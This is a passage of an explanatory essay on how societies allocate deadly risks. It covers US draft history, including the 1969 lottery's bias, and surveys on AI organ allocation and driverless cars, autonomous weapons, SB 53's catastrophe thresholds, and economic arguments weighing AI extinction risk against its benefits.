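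The later disputes broke out where the public process had been weakest: over boundaries that the committee chose not to redraw, phone calls that bypassed the list, and decisions at the bedside. The dispute over age did not return, although no part of the formula had been debated more publicly. This suggests that openness did not cause the later disputes or merely move the conflict elsewhere. However, this is one case, and dialysis made it easier, because most patients can survive for a while and wait for another kidney when one goes to somebody else.

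### Would people accept an AI system?

The national match is an algorithm that follows published rules rather than learning its own from data. A small survey suggests that many people would accept an AI system in its place. *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger et al., 2023) reports an online survey of 172 people in Britain, 69% of whom found the use of AI in liver allocation acceptable. Respondents expected AI to be more consistent and less biased than humans. They cared more about accuracy and impartiality than about empathy or whether they could understand the system's reasoning. Their main worries were that AI would miss important details of a case and make health care less human.

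Most respondents thought a patient's future contribution to society should not count, which would have ruled out much of what the Seattle committee did. But they thought past drinking should count, so the public may still want to judge patients' characters in some respects.

The survey also found that 73% of respondents would be no less likely to donate their own organs if AI allocated them. The other 27% matter more than they would in most uses of AI, because transplantation depends on voluntary donation. If an AI system got 5% more years of life out of each kidney but drove away 6% of donors, patients would gain about 1% fewer years of life in total (1.05 × 0.94 ≈ 0.99).

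## Conscription

Unlike a kidney formula, which distributes a benefit, a military draft distributes a risk of death. Both involve the two decisions Calabresi and Bobbitt describe. In a draft, the government first decides how many soldiers it needs and then who must serve. Over the past 160 years the United States has found soldiers through markets, local committees and lotteries, and lawmakers designed each system partly to answer complaints about an earlier one.

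### The three-hundred-dollar men

In March 1863, nearly two years into the Civil War, Congress made most Northern men aged 20 to 45 liable for military service. Officials drew names by lot in districts with too few volunteers. A man whose name was drawn could hire a substitute or pay the government $300, about a year's wages for a labourer. Supporters of the fee said it protected the poor by limiting the price of substitutes, because nobody would pay a substitute much more than $300 when he could pay the government instead. Of the roughly 207,000 men drafted during the war, 87,000 paid the fee, 74,000 sent substitutes and only 46,000 served in person.

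The draw began in New York City on Saturday 11 July. On Monday a crowd burned down a draft office, and more than 100 people died in four days of rioting. Rioters chased well-dressed men in the street, calling them "three-hundred-dollar men", and looted the houses of the rich. They also lynched Black men and burned an orphanage that housed more than 200 Black children, who escaped.

Many rioters hated the war's new aim of ending slavery as much as they hated the draft. That helps explain why they attacked Black New Yorkers, who had no part in setting the fee. President Lincoln had declared slaves in the rebel states free that January, and Democratic politicians and newspapers had warned white workers that freed slaves would come north and take their jobs. In June, employers had used Black workers to break a strike by mostly Irish dockers.

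In 1862, crowds in Wisconsin and Pennsylvania had violently resisted a militia draft that allowed substitutes but set no fee, so a draft could provoke riots without one. Still, the taunts in New York suggest that the fee added to the anger. Some white workers complained that the government had priced them at $300 when a slave sold for $1,000. They were objecting to a price on their lives, which is a taboo trade-off, and their comparison with slaves shows how closely the objection was tied to race.

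When the draft resumed in August, the city stayed calm. The thousands of troops standing guard may be enough to explain that, but the county had also borrowed money to buy substitutes for men who couldn't afford them. This kept the market in soldiers and extended it to the poor. Americans in the survey on paying kidney donors similarly minded payment much less when a public agency paid.

Congress abolished the $300 fee for almost everyone in July 1864, mainly because the army needed men more than money. It still let men hire substitutes, but the price of a substitute rose well above that amount. The reform removed the official price that had caused offence, but made it harder for a poor man to buy his way out of the draft.

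Other countries let men pay to avoid service and did not see such violence. Elster reports that France chose conscripts by lot and, from 1855, let them pay a tax that funded volunteers. In Norway between the world wars, men who drew an extra three weeks of service could buy a substitute. Three weeks of peacetime training demanded much less of a substitute than service in the Union army, so buying one in Norway may have seemed closer to a routine trade-off.

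### Boards of neighbours

When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, Congress banned men from hiring substitutes or paying to avoid service. The government combined a national lottery with local boards of civilians, who decided which men to excuse. *Randomization and Social Affairs* (Fienberg, 1971) quotes the war secretary, Newton Baker, promising to preserve "all those appearances of fairness which are necessary to satisfy the country".

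The United States had about 6,500 local draft boards in 1940 and some 4,000 during the Vietnam War, by which time the lottery had lapsed. Because the boards chose who would serve, no national official picked anyone. Each board was supposed to know its community, and a family that resented its decision had a grievance against a few neighbours rather than the president. A board resembled a jury, but it judged hundreds of men, so patterns in its decisions could become visible.

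Boards had wide latitude and used it unequally. *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?* (Johnson, Dawes and Conley, 2019) cites research showing that poor men, Black men, and men in large cities and certain regions were conscripted at higher rates. National rules added to the inequality by letting full-time college students postpone service, often until the army no longer wanted them. In a 1965 memo, the Selective Service System, which ran the draft, described how the threat of being drafted "channeled" young men into useful studies and jobs.

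A student deferment could cost a family far more in tuition and lost wages than the $300 fee. But the family paid a college for an education, and safety came with it. The exchange was indirect, as with Raz's friend who moves away for a better job, which may be why deferments lasted two decades and the fee only sixteen months. Deferments became harder to defend as the Vietnam War grew. About 27 million American men came of age during the war and 2.2 million of them went to Vietnam, so people could easily see who had stayed at home.

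### Capsules in a bowl

President Lyndon Johnson proposed a draft lottery in 1967, calling random selection "the only method which approaches complete fairness" among men who were equally eligible. Congress forbade him to introduce one without its approval. According to Fienberg, opponents feared that fewer men would enlist or train as officers once some knew they would not be drafted, but did not object to randomness itself. Richard Nixon persuaded Congress to lift the ban in 1969.

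On 1 December 1969, US officials drew 366 capsules, each containing a date, from a glass bowl on live television. The first date was 14 September, so men born on that day would be drafted first. The draw covered men aged 19 to 25 nationwide. Men born on the first 195 dates drawn were eventually called up, according to LibreTexts' *The Vietnam War Draft Lottery*.

If the draw had been fair, the dates in each month would have had an average position of about 183.5. These are the actual averages, which Johnson and colleagues reproduce:

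| Month | Average position | Month | Average position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 201.2 | July | 181.5 |
| February | 203.0 | August | 173.5 |
| March | 225.8 | September | 157.3 |
| April | 203.7 | October | 182.5 |
| May | 208.0 | November | 148.7 |
| June | 195.7 | December | 121.5 |

Men born late in the year tended to have low numbers. Starr (1997), in *Nonrandom Risk*, sets out a simple test of whether this could be chance. Of the 183 dates drawn first, 74 fell in the first half of the year and 109 in the second, when a fair draw would give about 91.5 of each. The 183 dates drawn last show the same gap in reverse. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared gaps, each divided by the expected number:

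4 × (17.5² ÷ 91.5) ≈ 13.4

A fair draw would produce a figure this large less than once in 2,000 attempts.

Fienberg's account of the preparations explains the pattern. Two officials filled the capsules month by month. They put January's in a box, poured February's on the other side of a cardboard divider, pushed the two batches together, and did the same with each later month. So they mixed January's capsules with others eleven times and December's only once. One of them shook the box and carried it up and down three flights of stairs before an official poured the capsules into the bowl, where nobody stirred them. The people drawing mostly took capsules from the top.

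The agency had made a similar mistake before. In the 1940 lottery, which used serial numbers, no number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws.

Elster argues that a lottery can be fair even if some outcomes are likelier than others, provided that nobody involved knows which. By that standard the 1969 draft lottery was fair, because the officials didn't know which end of the box they had poured from, and nobody had planned to favour men born in March. Unlike the local boards' bias, the lottery's bias also had little to do with wealth or race. But Elster adds that people must believe the method is unbiased, and many had reason to doubt it after The New York Times reported the statisticians' findings in January 1970.

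The government let the results stand but changed the procedure for the next draw. Curtis Tarr, the new head of the Selective Service, sent an officer to consult statisticians, including John Tukey of Princeton. Tukey thought a table of random numbers was more reliable than any bowl, but accepted that a public lottery needed a visible drawing. Officials chose two rotating drums, one for dates and one for numbers, and on Tukey's advice tested them with black and white capsules to see how long the mixing took. For the July 1970 draw, they loaded both drums in an order taken from random number tables and turned them for an hour. Starr quotes a textbook that called the procedure "awful" but "random," and finds no sign of bias in the result.

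### What the lottery changed

Under the lottery, most men learned much sooner whether they were likely to be drafted. Previously, a man could spend years wondering whether his board would call him before he turned 26. The lottery limited the main risk to a single year, and a man with number 350 could make plans knowing he was unlikely to be called.

The draft lottery did not make the war acceptable. Some of the largest student protests in American history followed in May 1970, after Nixon sent troops into Cambodia and soldiers shot students at Kent State University. Opposition to the draft did fade over the next two years, but the government was also withdrawing from Vietnam, and the number of men drafted fell from about 284,000 in 1969 to 163,000 in 1970 and 94,000 in 1971. Nobody can separate the effect of the fairer method from the effects of the withdrawal and smaller drafts. Students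 also kept their deferments at first, and Congress did not let the president stop granting new ones until 1971.

A draft lottery may spare officials from judging anyone, but it can still affect the losers' politics and how they see themselves. The political scientists Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker compared college-bound men with different lottery numbers and found that those with low numbers turned more strongly against the war and became more liberal, with effects that lasted for decades. Elster cites a study of young men in the draft lottery in which the losers tended to think less of themselves afterwards, although they had lost only by chance. He relates this to a common wish to believe that the world is just, which makes pure bad luck hard to accept.

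### Paying soldiers enough

Nixon had also promised to end the draft. In 1970 a commission he had appointed, which included the economist Milton Friedman, argued that conscription is a hidden tax. Suppose the army pays $3,000 a year to a conscript who would have volunteered for $8,000. He in effect pays a tax of $5,000 a year. Higher pay would move that cost to taxpayers, and everyone in uniform would have chosen to be there. Draft calls ended in the winter of 1972–73, and the government has relied on volunteers since.

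Critics replied that this brought back the injustice of 1863, since people with few other prospects would risk their lives for money while the rich stayed at home. The evidence only partly supports them. The American forces require certain test scores and usually a high-school diploma, which excludes many of the poorest applicants. Recruits come mainly from middle-income neighbourhoods, and the poorest and richest areas are both somewhat underrepresented. Defenders of the volunteer force add that closing a well-paid job to poor people doesn't improve their choices.

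This reply does not meet every objection. If their children seldom serve, legislators may underestimate the human toll of a war, however well the army pays. The philosopher Michael Sandel raises another objection that higher pay would not meet. He compares military service to jury duty, which Americans may not hire someone else to do because they regard it as a duty of citizenship.

Most Americans accept paying soldiers, although this exchanges money for a risk of death, as hiring a substitute to avoid the draft did. One likely reason is that a substitute took the place of a particular man, whose neighbours knew what he had paid. A volunteer replaces no particular person, and taxpayers share the cost. People also describe enlistment as service, so the wage seems less like the price of a life.

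### Drafts in waiting

Several European governments now want more soldiers than they can easily recruit. *Von Totalförsvar bis Freiwilligendienst* (Weber, 2026) finds that most rely on voluntary schemes but keep the option of reviving compulsory duties. Germany, which suspended conscription in 2011, is an example. Under a law in force since January 2026, young men must answer a questionnaire about their fitness and willingness to serve, but service remains voluntary. If too few volunteer, parliament can vote to make it compulsory, and the law permits a lottery if more men are eligible than the army needs.

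The coalition parties had considered drawing lots earlier in the process, to choose which men to summon for medical screening. That plan collapsed in October 2025 after the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, opposed it. He wanted to screen every man in each year group so that the army would know whom it could call up. The final law therefore postpones both the draw and any decision to compel men to serve.

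The postponement may be short. Williams reports in *Germany cannot find enough soldiers* (2026) that the government had contacted nearly 300,000 eighteen-year-olds and that only 530 had final confirmation of enlistment by 18 June. Germany has about 187,000 soldiers and wants 260,000 by 2035. Compulsory screening will start nationwide in July 2027, although hundreds of men received summonses this summer, according to ntv's *Bundeswehr beginnt mit Pflicht-Musterungen* (2026). As of late 2026 parliament has not voted for compulsory service, so Germans have not yet experienced a real draw.

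The United States has no draft either, but men must register for one at 18. A December 2025 law requires the Selective Service to register them automatically from 19 December 2026, using other agencies' data. One sponsor, Representative Chrissy Houlahan, said the change would save taxpayers money and make the law easier to follow (ABC News, *What to know about the automatic system to register young men*, 2026). Many states already register men when they get a driving licence. A draft would need another act of Congress. A lottery by birthday would then set the order in which men were called (The Washington Times, 2026).

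With weeks to go, it is unclear whether the system will start on time. Hasbrouck (2026) reports in *Selective Service Withdraws Proposed Rules for ‘Automatic’ Draft Registration* that the agency withdrew its proposed rules in July. Hasbrouck, who went to prison in the 1980s for organising resistance to registration, presumes that the White House feared drawing attention to an unpopular draft during the war with Iran, though neither the White House nor the agency has explained the decision. According to an anti-draft campaign's flyer, *Automatic Registration for a Military Draft?!* (2026), the agency had still published no details by 27 November.

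Houlahan presents registration as a routine matter of cost and convenience. Opponents see a larger change, because millions of men have failed or refused to register, which, according to the flyer, has made a draft practically impossible. Automatic registration would take away that quiet form of refusal, and young men would no longer have to think about what they are signing up for.

### When people accept a draw

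Boyle, in *Tragic Random Choices*, describes a British survey in which most respondents thought it very unfair for a doctor to toss a coin to choose between two dying patients. This may not show that people dislike lotteries whenever lives are at stake, because respondents were offered no alternative to the coin and weren't told whether the patients were equally ill. Boyle also reports that people with first-hand experience of the lottery for places at Dutch medical schools viewed random selection much more favourably.

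Elster finds that societies have used lots more often to assign burdens than to hand out scarce goods, and his recurring examples are soldiers and jurors. He offers several reasons why lots suit a draft. Military service is hard to divide, since it is often more efficient to train half of an age group for two years than all of it for one. If the army chose by physical fitness, some men would injure themselves to avoid service, as many have done. And when officials have no good reason to send one man rather than another, they can draw lots instead of inventing a reason.

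Lotteries seem less fair when people agree on a relevant difference between the candidates. In 1945 the US Army decided which soldiers could go home first by awarding points for length and danger of service and for dependent children. It had surveyed opinion beforehand, and Elster thinks the system succeeded because most people agreed that past service mattered most and because the army could measure it. He doubts that anyone could devise a similar system for choosing whom to send into an ongoing war.

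The same reasoning applies to other burdens that must fall on some people, such as power cuts when a country is short of electricity. Most people would exempt hospitals, and a lottery among the other districts would be easy to defend. It would be much harder to defend if wealthy districts could buy their way out, or if the government could have avoided the shortage. The draft's history suggests settling the exemptions before the draw, while nobody knows who will lose, and asking independent experts how to run the draw. The Selective Service asked such experts only after the 1969 lottery had gone wrong.

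## AI decisions about life and death

A draft lottery publicly selects particular men by number and exposes them to a risk of death. AI policies usually spread such risks less visibly, so it is often unclear whether people will see a decision as routine, taboo or tragic. Driverless cars offer the best evidence because they already carry passengers and have hurt people.

### How safe a driverless car must be

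A regulator who licenses driverless cars can expect them to kill somebody eventually. Human drivers kill people too, so the regulator is weighing deaths against deaths, which is a tragic trade-off. Waiting for a better car also leads to deaths. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared scenarios in which the cars are introduced once they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Introducing them at 10% saved the most lives, some 500,000 according to Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what’s safe enough?* An earlier introduction would prevent crashes sooner, and the additional driving would help engineers improve the cars faster.

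The safety engineer Philip Koopman would instead wait until self-driving cars are about ten times safer than a human driver. He argues that nobody can measure their safety precisely in advance, so a car that seems 10% safer might be more dangerous. Kalra's forecasts assume a car that truly is 10% safer, which Koopman doubts anyone can know. The two therefore disagree more about how far to trust the tests than about the value of life.

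The public wants driverless cars to be much safer than the average human driver. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) surveyed 4,566 Americans in three studies. In the first, only 11% said they would ride in a driverless car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver. In the third, participants on average wanted a driverless taxi to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human taxi driver to be safer than only 68%.

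People hold driverless cars to a high standard partly because they overrate their own driving. The median participant in the first study thought that two-thirds of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. In the third study, the researchers told half of the participants about this bias. Those participants rated themselves lower (at the 61st percentile instead of the 73rd) and demanded less of a human taxi driver, but their demands of the driverless car stayed about the same, so something besides this bias also keeps the standard high.

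These questions were about taking a ride, which anyone can decline. Pedestrians have to share the road with driverless cars, but they may object to them less. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 survey in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed driverless cars more favourably than drivers did, perhaps because human drivers already endanger them.

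Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas and now has a long enough record to show whether good performance wins people over. The company publishes its own comparison with human drivers, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has published an independent one, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS study |
| --- | --- | --- |
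| Driverless miles | Over 270 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, from 2021 to 2024 |
| Crashes with injuries | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Other main result | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death | 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to police |

The close agreement on injuries makes the company's figures more credible, but Waymo's advantage varies by city. In the IIHS study, its overall crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% below in San Francisco and 4% above in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) also say the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The record contains little information about deaths because they are rare. Roughly 1.2 Americans die on the road per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 270 million average miles.

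Bishop's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that 71% of 5,119 adults surveyed that February said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Among those who had already ridden in one, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* found a similar gap among 8,567 adults at about the same time, with 72% of past riders and 21% of others saying they would be comfortable riding alone. Nervous people are less likely to try a driverless taxi, so the ride itself can't explain the whole gap.

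If riding does reassure people, much of their resistance is about how well the cars drive. But about three in four of Batur and Pendyala's respondents wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and as many wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport. People who had ridden in a driverless car were no less likely to want either. In a survey of 2,081 people described in hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*, 26% would not consider a robotaxi under any circumstances.

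InsideEVs reports that 56% of women in areas served by Waymo worried more about the safety of self-driving technology than about harassment or assault by a human driver. Outside those areas, 69% did.

### After a crash

Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. If that is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 (841 ÷ 0.82), and Waymo's cars had about 185. Reporters can interview people hurt in those 185 crashes, but nobody can identify who would have been hurt in the other 841.

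In October 2025 a Waymo car killed KitKat, a popular nine-year-old cat in San Francisco. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla also develops driverless cars, replied that "many pets will be saved by autonomy". He may be right, but his prediction is unlikely to comfort people mourning KitKat. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be "flawless" while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

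*The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2024) reports that people in experiments consistently judge a crash to be more severe and less acceptable if a driverless car caused it than if a human driver did.

One possible reason is betrayal aversion, the tendency to react especially badly when a safety device causes harm. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff in which participants awarded higher punitive damages for a fire started by a smoke alarm than for one started by a refrigerator. Participants also chose between a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working and a second with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. For every 10,000 people, the second vaccine protects 100 more and harms one, yet participants chose the first.

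That choice is a mistake only if the disease seriously harms more than one in a hundred unprotected people. Below that rate, the first vaccine does less damage. This defense doesn't apply to driverless cars, because the comparison already counts injuries on both sides. Shariff and colleagues conclude that advertising safety may hurt manufacturers, since each crash then looks like a broken promise.

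Strict decisions by officials can be rational. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction site on Highway 101 and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and there was no collision on Highway 101. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the company then suspended freeway rides in all its markets, having already halted them once in California that year.

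The ban came after Waymo's cars had kept driving into construction sites even after the company took corrective action. Waymo's low average crash rate comes mostly from city streets, so it offers little reassurance to a road worker on a freeway. The ban also stops short of demanding perfection, since the DMV will let Waymo return once it proves that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes.

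Concealing an accident can do a company more lasting damage than the accident itself. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it said the company had not shown officials the footage of the dragging. Cruise at first disputed this, but later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. Cruise might have survived the accident, which another driver caused, if it had been candid about it.

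Most people see driverless cars as a routine choice about fares and convenience until something goes wrong. After a crash, critics can describe the same choice as a taboo trade-off between safety and profit, while the company calls it a tragic one, arguing that more people would have died with human drivers. Waymo has good evidence for its description. But someone who thinks the company skimped on safety will want to know whether it could have prevented that particular crash, which average safety figures don't show.

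### Whom the car should protect

A self-driving car distributes risk even when it doesn't crash. Bonnefon and colleagues give the example of a car driving between a cyclist and a truck. If it keeps further from the truck, its passengers are safer but the cyclist is in more danger. Over millions of trips, a few centimetres could determine who gets hurt, though nobody picks a victim and few people notice.

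People notice the trade-off much more when they imagine a car that must hit one person or another. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German government published twenty rules for automated driving. The rules allow driverless cars only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers. In an unavoidable accident, they forbid any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Engineers may program a car to reduce the overall number of injuries, but they may not weigh one victim against another. The commission could not agree on whether a car should put its passengers or other road users first. In 2021 a German law made the ban on weighing lives by personal features binding.

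The ban seems to conflict with the largest study of the subject. In the Moral Machine, an online game that Edmond Awad and colleagues described in 2018, millions of people around the world chose whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. They tended to spare the young over the old and, to a lesser degree, executives over homeless people. The Seattle dialysis committee had shocked the public by showing similar preferences.

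But the game forced players to choose between two groups, with no option to say that the car should ignore age or status. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added such an option in 2020, most participants chose it. As in Bartels and Medin's experiment on fish, the format of the question strongly influenced the answers. The German rule is probably closer to what people want than the Moral Machine suggests. Like a lottery, it also spares engineers from having to say whose life counts for more.

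In surveys published in 2016, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that most people approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians. They wanted other people to buy such cars, but preferred to ride in one that protected its passengers. Manufacturers have little to gain from saying whom their cars would protect. When a Mercedes manager seemed to say in 2016 that the company's cars would save their occupants first, newspapers accused the company of being willing to run over children, and Mercedes denied having any such policy.

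### Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that such weapons would treat the people they kill as objects. In his view, only someone who can understand what killing means and could decide to show mercy should take a life. This objection is based on principle, because making a weapon more accurate would not give it that understanding.

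The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous weapons could save civilians because robots don't panic or take revenge, and can hold their fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. This finding complicates the argument that relying on human soldiers protects dignity. But Arkin's case depends on weapons that can tell civilians from fighters, and he presented such weapons as a goal for research.

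If 100 attacks under human control would kill ten civilians and 100 by autonomous weapons would kill six, rejecting the autonomous weapons would mean accepting four more civilian deaths to keep the decision in human hands. That is a tragic trade-off between lives and dignity. If a government's real reason for buying the weapons is that they cost less than soldiers, the trade-off becomes taboo.

Critics of the dignity objection, such as the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, doubt that it applies only to autonomous weapons. A person killed by an artillery shell gets no more individual consideration than one killed by a robot. Defenders can reply that a human chose to fire the shell, but a human also chooses to launch an autonomous weapon, so the objection has to be about how closely that choice must be tied to each death. A commander who releases a weapon against one tank for ten minutes is much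 like a gunner, while one who releases a thousand drones over a city for a week has no idea whom they will kill.

Polls suggest that many people share the objection. In a late 2020 Ipsos poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 62% of respondents across 28 countries opposed the use of autonomous weapons and 21% supported it. About two-thirds of the opponents agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. The poll was taken before the war in Ukraine made drones familiar, and the question did not mention lives the weapons might save.

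Experiments that do mention such benefits find less opposition to autonomous weapons. The political scientist Michael Horowitz reported in 2016 that Americans became more supportive when they read that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives, or that other countries were developing them. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, tested the reasons for opposition separately. Americans' views depended strongly on whether they believed that autonomous weapons made more mistakes than weapons under human control, and there was only limited evidence that concern for dignity drove their opposition.

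People may say the weapons cross a moral line partly because they expect them to kill the wrong people. If so, much of the opposition would depend on how well the weapons perform, though agreeing with a scenario in a survey is easier than accepting a real death. Chan and Kurtis's experiment, which raises the weapons' performance step by step, should give a better estimate of how many opponents would never change their minds.

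### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Lawmakers who regulate advanced AI have to define how bad a disaster must be to get special treatment in the law. Their thresholds put numbers of victims next to sums of money, which looks like the kind of comparison people find offensive. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The table gives the law's threshold and two others.

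| Document | Victims | Money | Money divided by victims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | $20 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion in damage | $10 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | "Thousands" killed or gravely injured | "Hundreds of billions" of dollars in economic damage | $100 million, if these mean 2,000 people and $200 billion |

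New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. OpenAI's framework is its own policy for deciding which dangerous model abilities need safeguards.

For SB 53 the sum is $1,000,000,000 ÷ 50 = $20 million per person, not far above the $14.2 million at which the Department of Transportation values a statistical life. But the ratio isn't a price, because the two halves of the threshold are joined by "or". Suppose an AI-assisted attack kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property. If each life had a price of $20 million, the total harm would be

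40 × $20 million + $900 million = $1.7 billion,

well over the threshold. Under SB 53 the attack falls short, because it passes neither test and the law doesn't add them up. Conversely, an attack that kills 60 people passes however little property it destroys and however much money the AI has earned. With a price, enough money could make up for the deaths, and here no amount can. The law also counts a serious injury the same as a death, which would make no sense if the legislators had been trying to value lives.

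SB 53 still implies a comparison between harm to people and financial damage, since the legislators must have thought that 50 victims and a billion dollars of damage deserved roughly similar attention. Few people seem to have taken offence. The public argument was mainly about the burden on companies and whether the federal government should override state AI laws. Perhaps hardly anyone read the bill's definitions, but Oregon's list of treatments was also a dull official document, and people still ridiculed it for ranking a dental cap just above life-saving surgery.

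Oregon's list determined which patients the state would not pay for, whereas SB 53 doesn't deny anyone anything. Its thresholds set when a company must take extra care, and the victims are hypothetical so far, so a critic can't easily say that California is willing to let 50 people die. The law also applies below the threshold, since a developer must report any incident in which it loses control of a model and even one person dies or is injured.

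A numerical death threshold could still cause outrage later. If an AI system helped somebody kill 30 people and the developer's lawyers argued that this was not legally a catastrophe, the threshold would seem to permit smaller massacres. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have partly avoided that risk because it referred to "mass casualties" from certain weapons without giving a number. Vague wording is harder for critics to quote, but it also leaves companies less sure what they must prevent.

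### Cures against extinction

The largest trade-off of this kind is over how fast to develop AI. In the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, personally estimates a more than 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade, though he considers current models low-risk. Supporters of rapid progress answer that advanced AI could make people far richer and cure diseases that now kill millions.

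In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones calculates how much risk such benefits could justify. In his simplest example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about six times a year's consumption. Using AI for another year therefore adds 10% of a year's consumption, while the risk of death is equivalent to losing 6% (1% × 6), so society should continue. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so this multiple rises above six. Once it reaches 10, the loss equals the gain and society should stop.

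How soon that happens depends almost entirely on how quickly people tire of extra consumption:

| Value of each further doubling of consumption | When to stop | Consumption by then | Total risk of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same as the last | After 40 years | 55 times as high | 33% |
| Half as much as the last | After about 4½ years | 57% higher | 4% |

In the first row, society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for enormous wealth. In the second row, even enormous wealth justifies little risk, and economists often find that row's assumption at least as realistic.

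The tolerable risk is higher if AI lengthens lives. Suppose AI could cut the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Someone who cared only about life expectancy would accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 50%, since a 50% chance of 200 years gives the same expected lifespan as a certain 100 years. Jones assumes that people care less about the distant future, which lowers the tolerable risk to roughly 25% to 30%. That is still several times the risk that wealth alone could justify in the second row of the table.

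The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this reasoning much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. The condition is ageing. If people now alive have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could extend that to 1,400 years by keeping everybody as healthy as a young adult, then building it raises their life expectancy unless the risk of extinction is above

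1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

Bostrom wouldn't necessarily rush ahead at 97%, because waiting may make the technology safer. Suppose building it today carries a 20% risk, and 1% of people will die in the next year anyway. Someone who wants the best chance of reaching the long future should wait a year only if the delay cuts the risk below about 19.2%, because 0.99 × (1 − 0.192) ≈ 0.80. Waiting is worthwhile while safety research is making fast progress, but once progress slows, each further year loses more lives than it saves. In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom recommends developing the technology quickly and pausing briefly before using it fully.

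Bostrom's conclusion depends on his deliberate choice to count only people who are already alive. In 2003 he argued that, if future generations count equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Interests also differ among the living, since an 80-year-old with cancer has little to lose from haste compared with a healthy child. And while surgeons operate only on patients who consent, AI development could put people at risk without their consent.

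Jones's 2025 paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the value of a statistical life to AI risk. At $14.2 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $142,000 to a typical American, which is more than a year's economic output per person. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of national income each year on reducing the risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. It is sometimes possible to lower the risk and speed up cures at the same time.

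If companies race ahead to make money, they trade human survival against profit, a taboo trade-off that almost nobody would defend when it is described that way. People who argue that AI will bring cures replace profit with patients who will die if progress slows. This turns the taboo trade-off into a tragic one, with lives at stake on both sides, and advocates of caution then have to justify the deaths that delay would cause. People can make this argument in good faith, because delay would cause deaths if AI can deliver the cures.

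The public shows little sign of accepting this description. According to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), 73% of Americans in a September poll were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. Neither question required respondents to weigh the danger against the lives that faster progress might save, so some might answer differently if one did.

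In the late 1980s, AIDS activists won a similar argument when they persuaded the US Food and Drug Administration to release experimental drugs sooner, because people were dying while the agency tested them. But the patients who took those drugs accepted the risk for themselves, while using superintelligence to find treatments would put everyone at risk, including people who had not asked for it.

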